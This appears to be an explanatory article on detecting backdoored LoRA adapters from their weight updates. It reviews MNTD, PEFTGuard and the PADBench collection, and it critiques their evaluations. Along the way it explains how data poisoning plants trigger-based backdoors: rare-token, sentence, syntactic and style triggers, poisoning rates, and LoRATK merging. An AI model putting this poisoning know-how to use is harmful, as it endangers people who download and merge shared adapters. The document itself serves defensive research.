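# Classifiers that detect backdoors from the weights of LoRA adapters

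## LoRA adapters, backdoors and the idea of a meta-classifier

A LoRA adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a large language model behaves. The user loads the adapter on top of the original model, called the base model, which stays unchanged. People train adapters to give a general model a narrower skill, and many publish them for others to download. An adapter can also carry a backdoor, which is behaviour that an attacker has chosen and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The file contains only numbers, so a person who opens it will not see the backdoor. Researchers have therefore tried to train classifiers that tell backdoored adapters from benign ones from the weights alone, without running the language model.

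### The weight update

LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed it as a cheap substitute for full fine-tuning, in which a developer retrains every weight of a model for each new task. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, each of which multiplies an incoming vector x. LoRA freezes such a matrix, W0, and adds a second, trainable path beside it:

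y = W0x + BAx

If W0 has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA then has the same shape as W0. This product is the weight update, ΔW, which is the change the adapter makes to that matrix. The number r is the rank, and it limits how complex the update can be, because A reduces the input to r numbers before B maps them to the output. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million values, while a LoRA adapter of rank 16 adjusts 131,072, or 1/128 as many.

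Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so at first the adapter changes nothing. Hu and colleagues also multiply the update by a constant, α/r, so that they have less to retune when they change the rank r.

Whoever trains an adapter also chooses its target modules, the matrices that receive an update. Hu and colleagues count six candidates in each layer of a transformer, the standard design of language models. Four belong to attention, which moves information between positions in the text: query (q), key (k), value (v) and output (o). The other two belong to the MLP block, which processes each position separately. Two adapters for the same base model can therefore differ in rank and target modules, so their files can hold different numbers of matrices or matrices of different shapes.

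Hu and colleagues cut the file for one GPT-3 task from 350 GB to 35 MB, using rank 4 and only q and v as target modules. A user can keep the adapter separate, or add BA into W0 once and run the merged model at the same speed as the original.

Files this small are easy to share. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of more than 10,000 adapters on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by January 2024. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) puts the number on public hubs in the hundreds of thousands, and adds that users often merge them after a quick sanity check at most. The hubs do little to sort them. For *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), researchers searched Hugging Face for adapters to two model families and drew 40 at random from each. Only 6 of the 80 passed their checks for the base model in question, and 66% of those that loaded had a different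 base model. Most of these are probably benign adapters with imprecise labels. But an update makes sense only when added to the W0 it was trained against, and this mismatch will matter for detectors too.

### How a backdoor gets into an adapter

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor, an adapter that outputs "HACKED" whenever the input contains the token "cf". The model answers a request for a soup recipe normally, but returns "HACKED" if the request also contains "cf". This payload is harmless, but an attacker could instead choose insecure code or a wrong label in a spam filter.

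To install the backdoor, the attacker only needs to control some of the training examples. Suppose the fine-tuning set holds 10,000 pairs of instruction and response. The attacker takes 300 of them, inserts "cf" somewhere in each instruction, replaces each response with "HACKED", and trains the adapter as usual. The adapter learns to do the task from the 9,700 untouched pairs. In the other 300, only "cf" reliably predicts the odd response, so the adapter learns to produce "HACKED" when "cf" appears. The poisoning rate is 3%, in the middle of the 1% to 5% range that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use. The attacker then measures the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

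The choice of "cf" goes back to *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020), which attacked BERT, an earlier language model, as a classifier of film reviews. The model gave a review complaining of a lifeless film about a heinous man a 0.10% chance of being positive, which rose to 100% when "cf" was inserted. Rare tokens make good triggers because a common word would set off the backdoor on innocent inputs, where somebody would notice. The attack barely showed up in ordinary testing. The clean model labelled 92.9% of normal reviews correctly, while versions poisoned by an attacker who knew the victim's training data scored between 91.5% and 93.1%. Those versions labelled every triggered negative review as positive. An attacker can also use a phrase, a sentence structure or a writing style as the trigger.

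Adapters make such an attack easier to spread. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes LoRATK, a method in which the attacker trains a single backdoored adapter on the feed-forward (MLP) layers and merges it with useful adapters published by others. Merging needs no further training, and the merged adapter keeps both the useful skill and the backdoor.

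### What the defender has to work with

A threat model states what the attacker and defender can do and what they know. In Sun and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can poison the fine-tuning data and choose the base model, rank and training method. The attacker wants the adapter to do its advertised task well, since otherwise nobody will download it. After publishing the adapter, the attacker has no further influence. The defender must label the adapter benign or backdoored from its weights, without knowing the training data, training settings, trigger or task.

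Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues narrow this further by assuming that the defender does not run the model and that the attacker does not try to evade the detector. The defender does not run the model because a hub hosts so many and because the trigger is unknown. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about a billion possible two-token triggers, and a defender who found the right one would still have to recognise the output as wrong. Assuming that the attacker does not try to evade detection makes the defender's task easier. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* illustrates how hard the search is even when the defender can run the model. Its benchmark covers a range of attacks on language models, including one built to escape detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably identified the backdoor itself.

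### From learned queries to the weights themselves

A meta-classifier is a classifier whose training examples are trained models. To build one, the defender trains many models, puts backdoors into some of them, labels each one, and fits a classifier to the labelled collection. The survey *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes this approach from methods that look for one particular anomaly in the weights and from methods that try to reconstruct the trigger. Its drawback is that the defender needs many models, both clean and backdoored.

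Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, worked out the best-known early version, MNTD ("Trojan" is another word for backdoor). For each task they trained 2,048 benign and 2,048 backdoored "shadow models" on a small clean dataset. They did not want to bet on one attack, so they drew a new one at random for every backdoored model. For an image x the triggered version is

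x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)t + αx)

where m is a mask that fixes the trigger's shape and place, t is its pattern and α its transparency. They also drew the target label at random, along with a poisoning rate between 5% and 50%.

Each shadow model then received the same ten inputs, called queries. Its combined outputs formed a description of the model, with 100 numbers for a task with ten classes. A small two-layer network turned that description into a score. The queries began as random noise, and gradient descent adjusted them together with the two-layer network's weights, moving them towards inputs on which benign and backdoored models give different outputs. *Universal Litmus Patterns Revealing Backdoor Attacks in CNNs* (2020) describes much the same idea for image networks, with hundreds of clean and poisoned models.

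MNTD reached an average AUC above 97% over nine combinations of task and attack (AUC measures how well the scores rank backdoored models above benign ones). Its lowest AUC was 89%, on film reviews, the only text task. Xu and colleagues also tried training on benign models alone and flagging whatever looked unusual. This worked well on some tasks but no better than guessing on others, which is a fair reason to accept the effort of making labelled backdoored examples.

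MNTD needs only the outputs of the model under test, which is an advantage when a company rents out a model and hides its weights. This advantage matters little for adapters, because their weights are public and each query requires loading and running a large base model.

The other approach is to give the classifier the weights themselves. An early trial, *MLDS* (2021), trained simple classifiers on 800 normal and 800 backdoored networks of each of five kinds. Most of the classifiers reached high accuracy on four of the five kinds. In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models* (2023), Langosco, Alex and colleagues trained a neural network that takes another network's parameters as its input, using about 4,000 clean and backdoored image classifiers. It was right more than 99% of the time when the test triggers came from the same distribution as the training triggers, but they claim only "some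 success" on other backdoors. Later versions of the method have also done worse on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones.

Raw weights are hard to classify partly because a network's hidden units have no natural order. Swapping two units along with all their connections rearranges the weights but doesn't change the function the network computes. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) detect backdoors with a logistic regression, which multiplies selected weights by learned coefficients and adds them up. On networks that recognise handwritten digits, each trained from its own random starting weights, the detector reached an AUC of 0.54, close to chance. Sorting the values within each weight tensor before classification removed the arbitrary order and raised the AUC to 0.87.

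The problem mostly does not affect models fine-tuned from a common starting point, because they inherit the same arrangement of units. Sorting tended to make detection worse for these models. Subtracting the shared starting weights from each model, combined with normalisation, raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in one contest round of TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoor detection, and from 0.90 to 0.97 in another.

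With an adapter, this subtraction is already done, since ΔW is exactly the difference between the adapted matrix and W0. All adapters for one base model share that model's arrangement of units, and the base model's own billions of weights don't obscure the change. The matrices A and B are not unique, because multiplying B by an invertible matrix and A by its inverse leaves the product BA unchanged, which is a reason to work from the product. Adapters also take little compute to train, so researchers can make the thousands of labelled examples that a meta-classifier needs. Sun and colleagues made 13,300 adapters for the PADBench benchmark and trained their detector, PEFTGuard, on them.

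Two findings of Huster and colleagues should temper the optimism. In the round they plotted, the average size of a model's weights was useless as a detection score, even though a backdoored model might be expected to have larger weights because it must react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier given the size of every tensor separately still reached 64% accuracy, but they could not say why those features worked. In a round where the test models and triggers differed from those in training, the main version of their detector fell to an AUC of 0.52. A meta-classifier learns whatever separates backdoored from clean models in its training collection, and that difference may not exist in other models.

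### Scores, thresholds and AUC

Nearly all these detectors give each adapter a score, with higher scores being more suspicious, and flag every adapter that scores at or above a threshold. Detection accuracy is the share of test adapters that the detector labels correctly at that threshold. On a test set with equal numbers of backdoored and benign adapters, random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The false positive rate is the share of benign adapters that the detector flags.

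AUC, which does not depend on a choice of threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. A perfect ranking gives 1, random scoring gives 0.5, and a completely reversed ranking gives 0.

The two measures can disagree badly, as six invented adapters show:

| Adapter | True label | Score | Verdict at threshold 0.5 | Verdict at threshold 0.25 |
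|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | benign | 0.05 | benign | benign |
| 2 | benign | 0.10 | benign | benign |
| 3 | benign | 0.20 | benign | benign |
| 4 | backdoored | 0.30 | benign | backdoored |
| 5 | backdoored | 0.35 | benign | backdoored |
| 6 | backdoored | 0.40 | benign | backdoored |

The backdoored adapter scores higher in all nine pairings of a backdoored adapter with a benign one, so the AUC is 1. But at a threshold of 0.5 the detector flags nothing, so it labels the three benign adapters correctly and misses all three backdoored ones, for an accuracy of 50%. With the same scores and a threshold of 0.25, the accuracy is 100%. If adapter 4 had scored 0.15, it would have ranked below one of the three benign adapters, and the AUC would have been 8/9, or about 0.89.

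In practice, defenders set the threshold using models whose labels they know. According to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), MNTD uses the median score of its shadow models, which for the six adapters above would be 0.25. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use a validation set and, where the two groups do not overlap, place the threshold a quarter of the way from the highest benign score to the lowest backdoored one, which here gives 0.225. Either rule works as long as new adapters score on the same scale as the old ones. Suppose a detector's threshold of 0.5 was learned from a collection in which backdoored adapters scored around 0.9. Adapters of another rank or from another dataset might all score lower, and every backdoored one could then fall below 0.5 even if the backdoored adapters still score higher than the benign ones.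 Correcting the threshold requires labelled adapters of the new kind, which a defender with an unfamiliar upload usually doesn't have.

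## How the labelled adapters of PADBench are made

A meta-classifier needs labelled adapters, and public hubs can't supply them because nobody knows which uploads carry a backdoor. Sun and colleagues therefore trained their own collection, PADBench, and presented it with their detector, PEFTGuard, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) describes PADBench as the largest library of backdoored adapters and uses it to train and test a different detector.

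### From a dataset to a labelled adapter

Sun and colleagues fine-tune each adapter on a random subset of a dataset. For some adapters, they first poison 5% of the examples in the subset. In a subset of 1,000 film reviews, for instance, 50 would contain the trigger and have the answer "positive", whatever the reviewer thought of the film. They label the adapters fine-tuned on poisoned subsets "backdoored" and the rest "benign".

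For most combinations of base model, dataset, attack and adapter settings, PADBench contains 250 backdoored and 250 clean adapters. The detector trains on 360 of these 500 adapters, with 40 held out for validation and 100 for testing. Each misclassified adapter in the test set lowers accuracy by one percentage point.

All 500 adapters in such a set have the same base model, task, rank and target modules. Sun and colleagues do not state how many examples each subset holds, but subsets of the same dataset probably overlap. IMDB contains 50,000 labelled reviews, and PADBench has 1,250 Llama-2-7B adapters for it, so the subsets could all be separate only if they averaged 40 reviews or fewer. An adapter in the test set was therefore probably trained on some of the same reviews as adapters in the training set.

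### The datasets and the attacks

Two of the five text datasets are classification tasks. IMDB consists of positive and negative film reviews, and AG News consists of news items in four categories (World, Sports, Business and Tech). Because the models are built to generate language, Sun and colleagues describe the task in a prompt and have the model write the category as text. They use four attacks on both datasets.

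RIPPLES, an attack by Kurita and colleagues, inserts a rare word such as "cf", "tq" or "mn" at a random position. InsertSent inserts a sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie with my friends last Friday." That sentence would hardly stand out in a film review but would look odd in a report on company profits.

The other two attacks rewrite the text. In the Syntactic attack, a paraphrasing model gives the text a fixed sentence structure, with a subordinate clause, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. "The plot makes no sense" might become "When you think about it, the plot makes no sense." In StyleBkd, a language model rewrites the text in a biblical style. A defender can't remove either trigger by deleting one suspicious word. Text can also match a trigger by accident, especially the syntactic one, since many ordinary sentences have that structure.

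The attacker's target is "positive" on IMDB and "World" on AG News. A benign adapter also gives these answers, so the backdoor only changes which inputs receive them. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, Sun and colleagues use only the InsertSent attack, with the trigger "no cross, no crown" and the target answer "idiot", which a benign adapter would have little reason to produce.

The remaining two datasets, toxic-backdoors-alpaca and toxic-backdoors-hard, derive from Alpaca, a collection for training models to follow instructions. Sun and colleagues took both, already poisoned, from Hugging Face. In both, the trigger is meant to produce a toxic response. The trigger in toxic-backdoors-alpaca is the string "SolidGoldMagikarp". The trigger in toxic-backdoors-hard is a sentence that varies in wording but always contains "Manchester United".

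PADBench also has two sets for models that process images. One uses a white square in the corner of a picture as its trigger. The other uses the phrase "no cross, no crown" in a question about a picture, with "BOMB" as the target answer.

### How the total reaches 13,300

Sun and colleagues list the size and average attack success rate of every set. Grouped by purpose, the sets add up as follows:

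| Adapters | Benign | Backdoored | Total | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, IMDB, four attacks | 250 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 0.943–0.998 |
| Llama-2-7B, AG News, four attacks | 250 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 0.927–0.986 |
| Llama-2-7B, SQuAD | 250 | 250 | 500 | 0.997 |
| Llama-2-7B, toxic-backdoors-alpaca | 250 | 250 | 500 | 0.964 |
| Llama-2-7B, toxic-backdoors-hard, six choices of target modules | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 0.926–0.979 |
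| Llama-2-7B, toxic-backdoors-hard, four variants of LoRA | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.112–0.796 |
| Llama-2-7B, toxic-backdoors-hard, eight other ranks | 400 | 400 | 800 | 0.585–0.846 |
| Five other language models, toxic-backdoors-hard | 1,250 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 0.479–0.843 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 250 | 250 | 500 | 1.000 |
| Two models that process images | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.649–0.921 |
| **Total** | **5,900** | **7,400** | **13,300** | |

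Twenty sets each have the standard 250 benign and 250 backdoored adapters, for a total of 10,000. The eight sets for other ranks have 50 benign and 50 backdoored adapters each, which adds 800.

The last 2,500 adapters are trained on IMDB and AG News, with Llama-2-7B as the base model. For each of these datasets, Sun and colleagues train one group of 250 benign adapters and reuse it for all four attacks. This saves 1,500 training runs, but the four results on a dataset are therefore not independent. When a detector trained on one attack is tested on another, only the backdoored adapters come from a new source. Unless the benign adapters are split the same way for every attack, some in the test set could also have been in the detector's training set.

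The default rank is 256, which is large compared with the rank of 4 that Hu and colleagues used for GPT-3. The default target modules are q and v. On Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, this adapter has 64 weight updates and about 134 million trained values. When Sun and colleagues vary the target modules, they adjust the rank to keep the number of trained values the same. An adapter for q alone has rank 512, and one for q, k, v and o has rank 128.

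The collection is less varied than its size suggests. Llama-2-7B is the base model for 9,300 of the adapters, or 70%, and the two toxic-output datasets account for 8,800, or about two thirds. Sun and colleagues divide those 8,800 inconsistently between the two datasets. In their table, they list the adapters with other target modules under toxic-backdoors-hard, as above, but in their text they describe them as trained on toxic-backdoors-alpaca.

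For the task-specific datasets, Sun and colleagues also check that the backdoored adapters still perform the intended task. On IMDB, the benign Llama-2-7B adapters classify 97.0% of clean reviews correctly, and the backdoored ones between 96.0% and 97.3%, depending on the attack. On AG News, the benign adapters score 94.0% and the backdoored ones between 93.8% and 94.3%, so a user who tested only the advertised task would not notice the backdoor. For the toxic-output datasets, Sun and colleagues measure only attack success, which they justify by saying that these datasets train general instruction-following. Two thirds of the collection therefore has no comparable check that the backdoored adapters work well enough for anyone to want to use them.

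### What the label "backdoored" records

Sun and colleagues label an adapter by its training data and keep it even if the backdoor turns out to be weak. This hardly matters for ordinary LoRA on Llama-2-7B at the default rank, where average attack success is above 0.9 for every dataset and attack. It can matter a great deal in other settings. On toxic-backdoors-hard, average attack success is 0.677 for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, 0.641 for ChatGLM-6B and 0.479 for Flan-T5-XL, so more than half of the triggered prompts fail to produce the toxic response on Flan-T5-XL.

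AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank of each update during training, has the lowest average attack success, at 0.112, or about one triggered prompt in nine. Its low rank can explain only part of this. The AdaLoRA adapters have rank 8, and ordinary LoRA adapters of rank 8 also have weaker backdoors than those of rank 256, but they still reach 0.585. LoRA+, which trains the matrix B with a higher learning rate than A, reaches 0.644 at the same rank.

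It is hard to know how much of the 0.112 comes from a backdoor, because a clean model can also sometimes produce the target output. In a separate IMDB experiment, Sun and colleagues report an attack success rate of 4.6% without an attack, presumably because even a clean model calls some negative reviews positive. They list no matching figure for the toxic-output sets. The backdoor would account for about six of the 11 percentage points if benign adapters gave toxic responses to 5% of the same prompts, and for nearly all 11 if they almost never did.

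Sun and colleagues keep the weak backdoors on purpose. They argue that when the attacker wants toxic output, even a model with a low attack success rate is a security risk that a detector should catch. This is reasonable for a hub that wants to know whether somebody has tampered with the training data, since even a mostly failed attack is a good reason to distrust the uploader.

A detection score on PADBench gives the share of adapters whose training data the detector identified correctly, whether or not the backdoors work. PEFTGuard labels every AdaLoRA test adapter correctly when it has trained on other AdaLoRA adapters, although their backdoors seldom work. It must therefore be detecting some trace that poisoned training leaves in the weights, which need not be the mechanism that makes a backdoor fire. A user who cares about harm might want a different measure, because a detector that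 missed only the failed backdoors would lose accuracy on PADBench but leave its users almost as safe.

Average attack success also hides differences between the adapters in a set. The Llama-2-7B adapters trained on toxic-backdoors-hard average 0.926, but Sun and colleagues plot them individually and find that their attack success varies. Reporting each adapter's attack success next to the detector's classification would show whether the detector mostly misses weak backdoors or strong ones.

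### What a benign adapter is

For IMDB, AG News and SQuAD, a benign adapter is easy to define because the original dataset is clean. The toxic-output datasets are already poisoned, so to get a benign version one could delete the triggered examples, replace their toxic responses with normal ones, or use the original Alpaca data. Sun and colleagues do not state which they did.

If the benign adapters never trained on toxic text, a classifier could separate them from the backdoored ones by finding signs of training on toxic text, whether or not the toxicity depended on a trigger. PADBench has no adapters trained on toxic responses without a trigger, which would help to show whether a classifier detects the backdoor or only the toxic training. The same doubt applies to the "idiot" answers on SQuAD, but much less to IMDB and AG News, where benign and backdoored adapters learn to write the same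 few words.

Sun and colleagues also leave out how they set the random seeds, which determine the starting values of A and have a large effect on the weights. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) trained the same adapter from 15 seeds, for a model that predicts brain activity. The adapters computed nearly the same function, yet the weight updates from two seeds had a cosine similarity of only 0.026, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. This happens because every row of the update BA is a combination of the rows of A, which starts out random and changes little in training. Each seed therefore confines the update to a different random part of the space.

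If all the adapters in a PADBench set began from the same A, their updates would be much easier to compare entry by entry than those of adapters from unrelated people, who choose their own seeds. If every adapter had its own seed, the detector would have had to find a pattern that holds across seeds, and its success would be more impressive. The worst case would be one seed for the benign adapters and another for the backdoored ones, since a classifier could then tell the groups apart without detecting the backdoor. Nothing suggests that Sun and colleagues did this, but their description does not rule it out.

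They have published their code and the collection on GitHub. Pitzalis and colleagues say the release includes the q and v weights for each adapter. If it contains only those weights, nobody can repeat the experiments on k and o from the released files.

The benign adapters in PADBench are a narrow sample of what people upload. In any one set, the same research group made them all for the same task with the same settings. Adapters on a hub do tasks as varied as writing code, translating and imitating an author, and their ranks and training recipes vary too. Many of them would differ from the benign adapters in PADBench far more than its backdoored adapters do, so the false positive rate on a PADBench test set is a poor estimate of how often a detector would flag harmless uploads.

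Backdoored uploads could also differ from the adapters in PADBench. All of PADBench's language-model adapters change only attention matrices, whereas LoRATK puts its backdoor in the MLP layers.

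## How PEFTGuard reads and classifies an adapter

Sun and colleagues trained the PEFTGuard detector on PADBench. It takes the weight updates from one adapter and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "benign". A fixed transformation first turns the adapter's matrices into a single array, which a neural network then classifies.

PEFTGuard is based on the idea that a weight update contains whatever the model learned in fine-tuning, so the weights of a backdoored adapter should differ from those of a benign one. As a first check, Sun and colleagues plotted the query parameters of LoRA adapters for RoBERTa, a small language model with 12 layers, using t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a flat map. The benign and backdoored adapters separated to some extent in every layer, even though t-SNE does not use labels.

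### From the adapter file to one array

Take a Llama-2-7B adapter with PADBench's default settings, rank 256 with q and v as target modules. The model has 32 layers, so the file holds 64 pairs of matrices. Each B has 4,096 rows and 256 columns, and each A has 256 rows and 4,096 columns. The transformation works as follows:

1. Multiply each B by its A. This gives 64 weight updates, ΔW = BA, of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers each.
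2. In every layer, put the q update and the v update together as an array of 2 × 4,096 × 4,096.
3. Join the arrays of all 32 layers into one of 64 × 4,096 × 4,096.

The result is a stack of 64 square matrices, starting with layer 1's q update, then layer 1's v update, then layer 2's q update, and so on. It contains about 1.07 billion numbers, 8 times as many as the 134 million in the file of a rank-256 adapter. A rank-8 adapter's file stores 4.2 million numbers, but its array is the same size, 256 times as large as the file's contents. At two bytes per number, each array takes up 2.1 GB, and the 360 arrays of a training set would fill about 770 GB. The multiplication takes little compute. At rank 256, it needs roughly as much arithmetic as Llama-2-7B needs to process 40 tokens of text.

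The product BA is larger than A and B together but adds no information, since A and B determine it. Sun and colleagues use the product because adapters differ in rank. A and B change shape with the rank, whereas BA is always 4,096 × 4,096 for these matrices, so one network can take in adapters of any rank. Using the product also means the network doesn't have to learn that different pairs of A and B can be equivalent.

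Sun and colleagues define the update as BA, without the constant α/r that Hu and colleagues multiply it by. This makes little difference when all adapters share one recipe, because the constant is the same for all of them and the network can adjust to it. It could matter when the rank varies. With α fixed at 16, the constant is 2 at rank 8 and 1/16 at rank 256, so the same BA would change the model 32 times as much at rank 8, but a detector that omits the constant would receive identical input.

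The stacking also assumes that the q and v updates have the same shape, which isn't true of every model. In Llama-3-8B, each group of four query heads shares one value head, so the v update has 1,024 rows and the q update has 4,096. Sun and colleagues report results for this model but do not explain in their paper how they stacked matrices of different sizes. They could have padded the smaller matrix with zeros, for example, or repeated its rows four times. Anyone who rebuilds the detector from the paper alone has to choose a method, and these two give the network different inputs.

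### The classifier

The network begins with a convolutional layer, which applies a small block of learned coefficients, called a filter, at many positions in the array. At each position, it multiplies the entries under the filter by the coefficients and adds the products to get one number. Such a layer can shrink a very large array with few coefficients. For example, a hypothetical filter that covers 8 × 8 entries on all 64 sheets and moves in steps of 8 would have 4,096 coefficients and produce a grid of 512 × 512 numbers, 1/4,096 the size of the input.

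Fully connected layers then use the smaller array to classify the adapter as backdoored or benign. Each unit in such a layer computes a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs. Sun and colleagues point out that these layers could not take the original array directly. A first layer with 128 units would need 137 billion coefficients, about 20 times the number of weights in Llama-2-7B.

Convolutions work well on images because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. Neighbouring entries in a weight matrix have no such general relationship, but an entry at a given position has the same role in every adapter in a set, because the adapters share a base model. The columns also match across the sheets. In Llama-2-7B, column j of every q and v update multiplies the j-th number of the vector that the layer receives, and each layer adds its results to a running vector whose coordinates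 stay in the same order. A filter that spans all the sheets can therefore combine entries that share an input coordinate.

Sun and colleagues train the network with supervised learning. They show it four adapters at a time and use Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.00002 to move its scores towards the labels. With 360 training adapters, one pass through the set takes 90 steps. They train the network three times for each experiment and report the average.

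### Results on adapters from the same recipe

In the main experiments, the training and test adapters share a base model, dataset, attack, rank and set of target modules. All the results below use Llama-2-7B as the base model. Each test set has 100 adapters, so three training runs produce 300 classifications. The last column shows how many of these were wrong, calculated from the average accuracy.

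| Dataset | Attack | Detection accuracy | AUC | Wrong verdicts in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | InsertSent | 100.00% | 1.000 | 0 |
| toxic-backdoors-alpaca | fixed word | 100.00% | 1.000 | 0 |
| toxic-backdoors-hard | varying sentence | 100.00% | 1.000 | 0 |
| AG News | InsertSent | 98.33% | 0.996 | 5 |
| AG News | RIPPLES | 100.00% | 1.000 | 0 |
| AG News | Syntactic | 99.33% | 0.998 | 2 |
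| AG News | StyleBkd | 100.00% | 1.000 | 0 |
| IMDB | InsertSent | 99.33% | 0.997 | 2 |
| IMDB | RIPPLES | 100.00% | 1.000 | 0 |
| IMDB | Syntactic | 99.00% | 0.984 | 3 |
| IMDB | StyleBkd | 99.67% | 1.000 | 1 |

PEFTGuard makes few errors, and none on toxic-backdoors-hard or StyleBkd on AG News, the two sets with the weakest backdoors. Their average attack success is 0.926 and 0.927, the lowest of the 11 sets. PEFTGuard makes two errors on InsertSent on IMDB, which has the highest average attack success, 0.998.

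PEFTGuard has its lowest AUC, 0.984, on the Syntactic attack on IMDB, where it misclassified exactly one of the 100 test adapters in each run. The other 99 were on the correct side of the threshold, so any backdoored and benign pair in the wrong order must include the misclassified adapter. With 50 adapters of each kind there are 2,500 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.984 means that about 40 of them were in the wrong order. If the misclassified adapter was backdoored, it scored below about 40 of the 50 benign ones, so a threshold low enough to catch it would have misclassified those 40. PEFTGuard may well have misclassified the same adapter in every run. That adapter's attack success rate would show whether training had failed to implant the backdoor.

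Sun and colleagues train a separate classifier for each of the other base models, because the size of the array depends on the model. The array for a Llama-2-13B adapter contains about 2.1 billion numbers, and the array for a RoBERTa adapter contains about 14 million.

| Base model | Detection accuracy | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.00% | 0.926 |
| Llama-2-13B | 99.67% | 0.835 |
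| Llama-3-8B | 100.00% | 0.843 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 100.00% | 0.677 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 99.33% | 0.641 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 100.00% | 0.479 |
| RoBERTa | 98.33% | 1.000 |

Stronger backdoors are again no easier to detect. RoBERTa has the most reliable backdoors and the lowest detection accuracy, while PEFTGuard classifies every Flan-T5-XL adapter correctly even though the backdoor fails on most triggered prompts in that model. Sun and colleagues describe all seven results as coming from toxic-backdoors-hard, but the RoBERTa adapters in their list of PADBench's contents come from IMDB, so the RoBERTa row differs from the others in task as well as base model.

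The AUC is 1.000 for all seven models, so where accuracy is below 100%, the network has ranked the adapters correctly, to three decimal places, but the threshold is slightly off. DoRA, a LoRA variant that treats the size and direction of the weights separately, shows this more clearly. Its accuracy averages 98.00% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points, which fits individual results of 95%, 99% and 100%, but its AUC is still 1.000. The worst run thus made five errors on adapters that it had ranked almost perfectly, even with the same recipe in training and testing. PEFTGuard also reaches 99.67% accuracy on QLoRA, which compresses the base model during training, and 100% on LoRA+.

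The choice of target modules did not affect accuracy. Sun and colleagues trained separate classifiers for adapters that change only q, only k, only v, both q and k, both q and v, or all four attention matrices, and each classifier reached 100% accuracy. On the two image-processing models in PADBench, accuracy was 99.67% and 99.33%.

### Smaller training sets and other networks

Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on fewer adapters from toxic-backdoors-hard while keeping the test set the same. With 100 training adapters, it classified 97% of the test adapters correctly and had an AUC of 0.995. With 200 or more, it classified all of them correctly.

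The PEFTGuard paper takes this as a sign that a defender facing a new kind of adapter could get a working detector quickly. This is fair, but the experiment also used 40 labelled adapters for validation, so the defender would have to fine-tune at least 140 adapters for the base model in question, half of them with a backdoor. The experiment also used a set on which PEFTGuard makes no errors with the full training data, and harder sets, such as InsertSent on AG News, might need more adapters.

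Another experiment used AG News adapters to compare the original network with versions that had parts replaced. The original network's result matches the one for the InsertSent attack, so both experiments probably used the same adapters.

| First stage of the network | Detection accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution (the original design) | 98.33% | 0.996 |
| Average pooling | 50.00% | 0.742 |
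| Max pooling | 89.33% | 0.903 |
| More convolutions, with pooling and fewer fully connected layers | 96.33% | 0.973 |
| The same, with residual layers in the middle | 98.00% | 0.986 |

Pooling shrinks an array without using learned coefficients. Average pooling replaces each block of entries with its mean, and max pooling with its largest entry. The last two networks use several convolutions, and the final one adds residual layers, which pass their input on alongside their output to make training easier. Neither beats the simpler original, so the exact architecture seems to matter little as long as it contains learned filters.

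### Where the signal may lie

The pooling results offer a clue about what separates the two groups, although Sun and colleagues do not pursue it, and what follows is inference. Consider two invented blocks of four entries:

| | Entries | Mean | Maximum | Filter with coefficients 1, −1, −1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.01, −0.01, −0.01, 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Backdoored | 0.03, −0.03, −0.03, 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

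The second block has larger entries, but positive and negative values cancel, so both means are zero. The maximum preserves the difference in size, and a learned filter can also detect a pattern of signs. If poisoned training mostly made the updates larger or gave their signs a distinctive pattern, average pooling would lose most of the evidence, max pooling would keep some of it, and a convolution could keep more. The results rank the three methods in the same order, with convolution best.

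The averages kept some useful information despite the 50% accuracy, since an AUC of 0.742 is well above chance. An accuracy of exactly 50% in all three runs suggests that the network gave every adapter the same label. Averaging may have made the input values too small to learn from. The mean of 64 values with random signs is typically about an eighth as large as one of them, and bigger blocks shrink it further. Sun and colleagues do not mention rescaling the pooled values or changing the learning rate. Averaging the absolute values would have been a better test, because it shrinks the array just as much but keeps the size of the entries.

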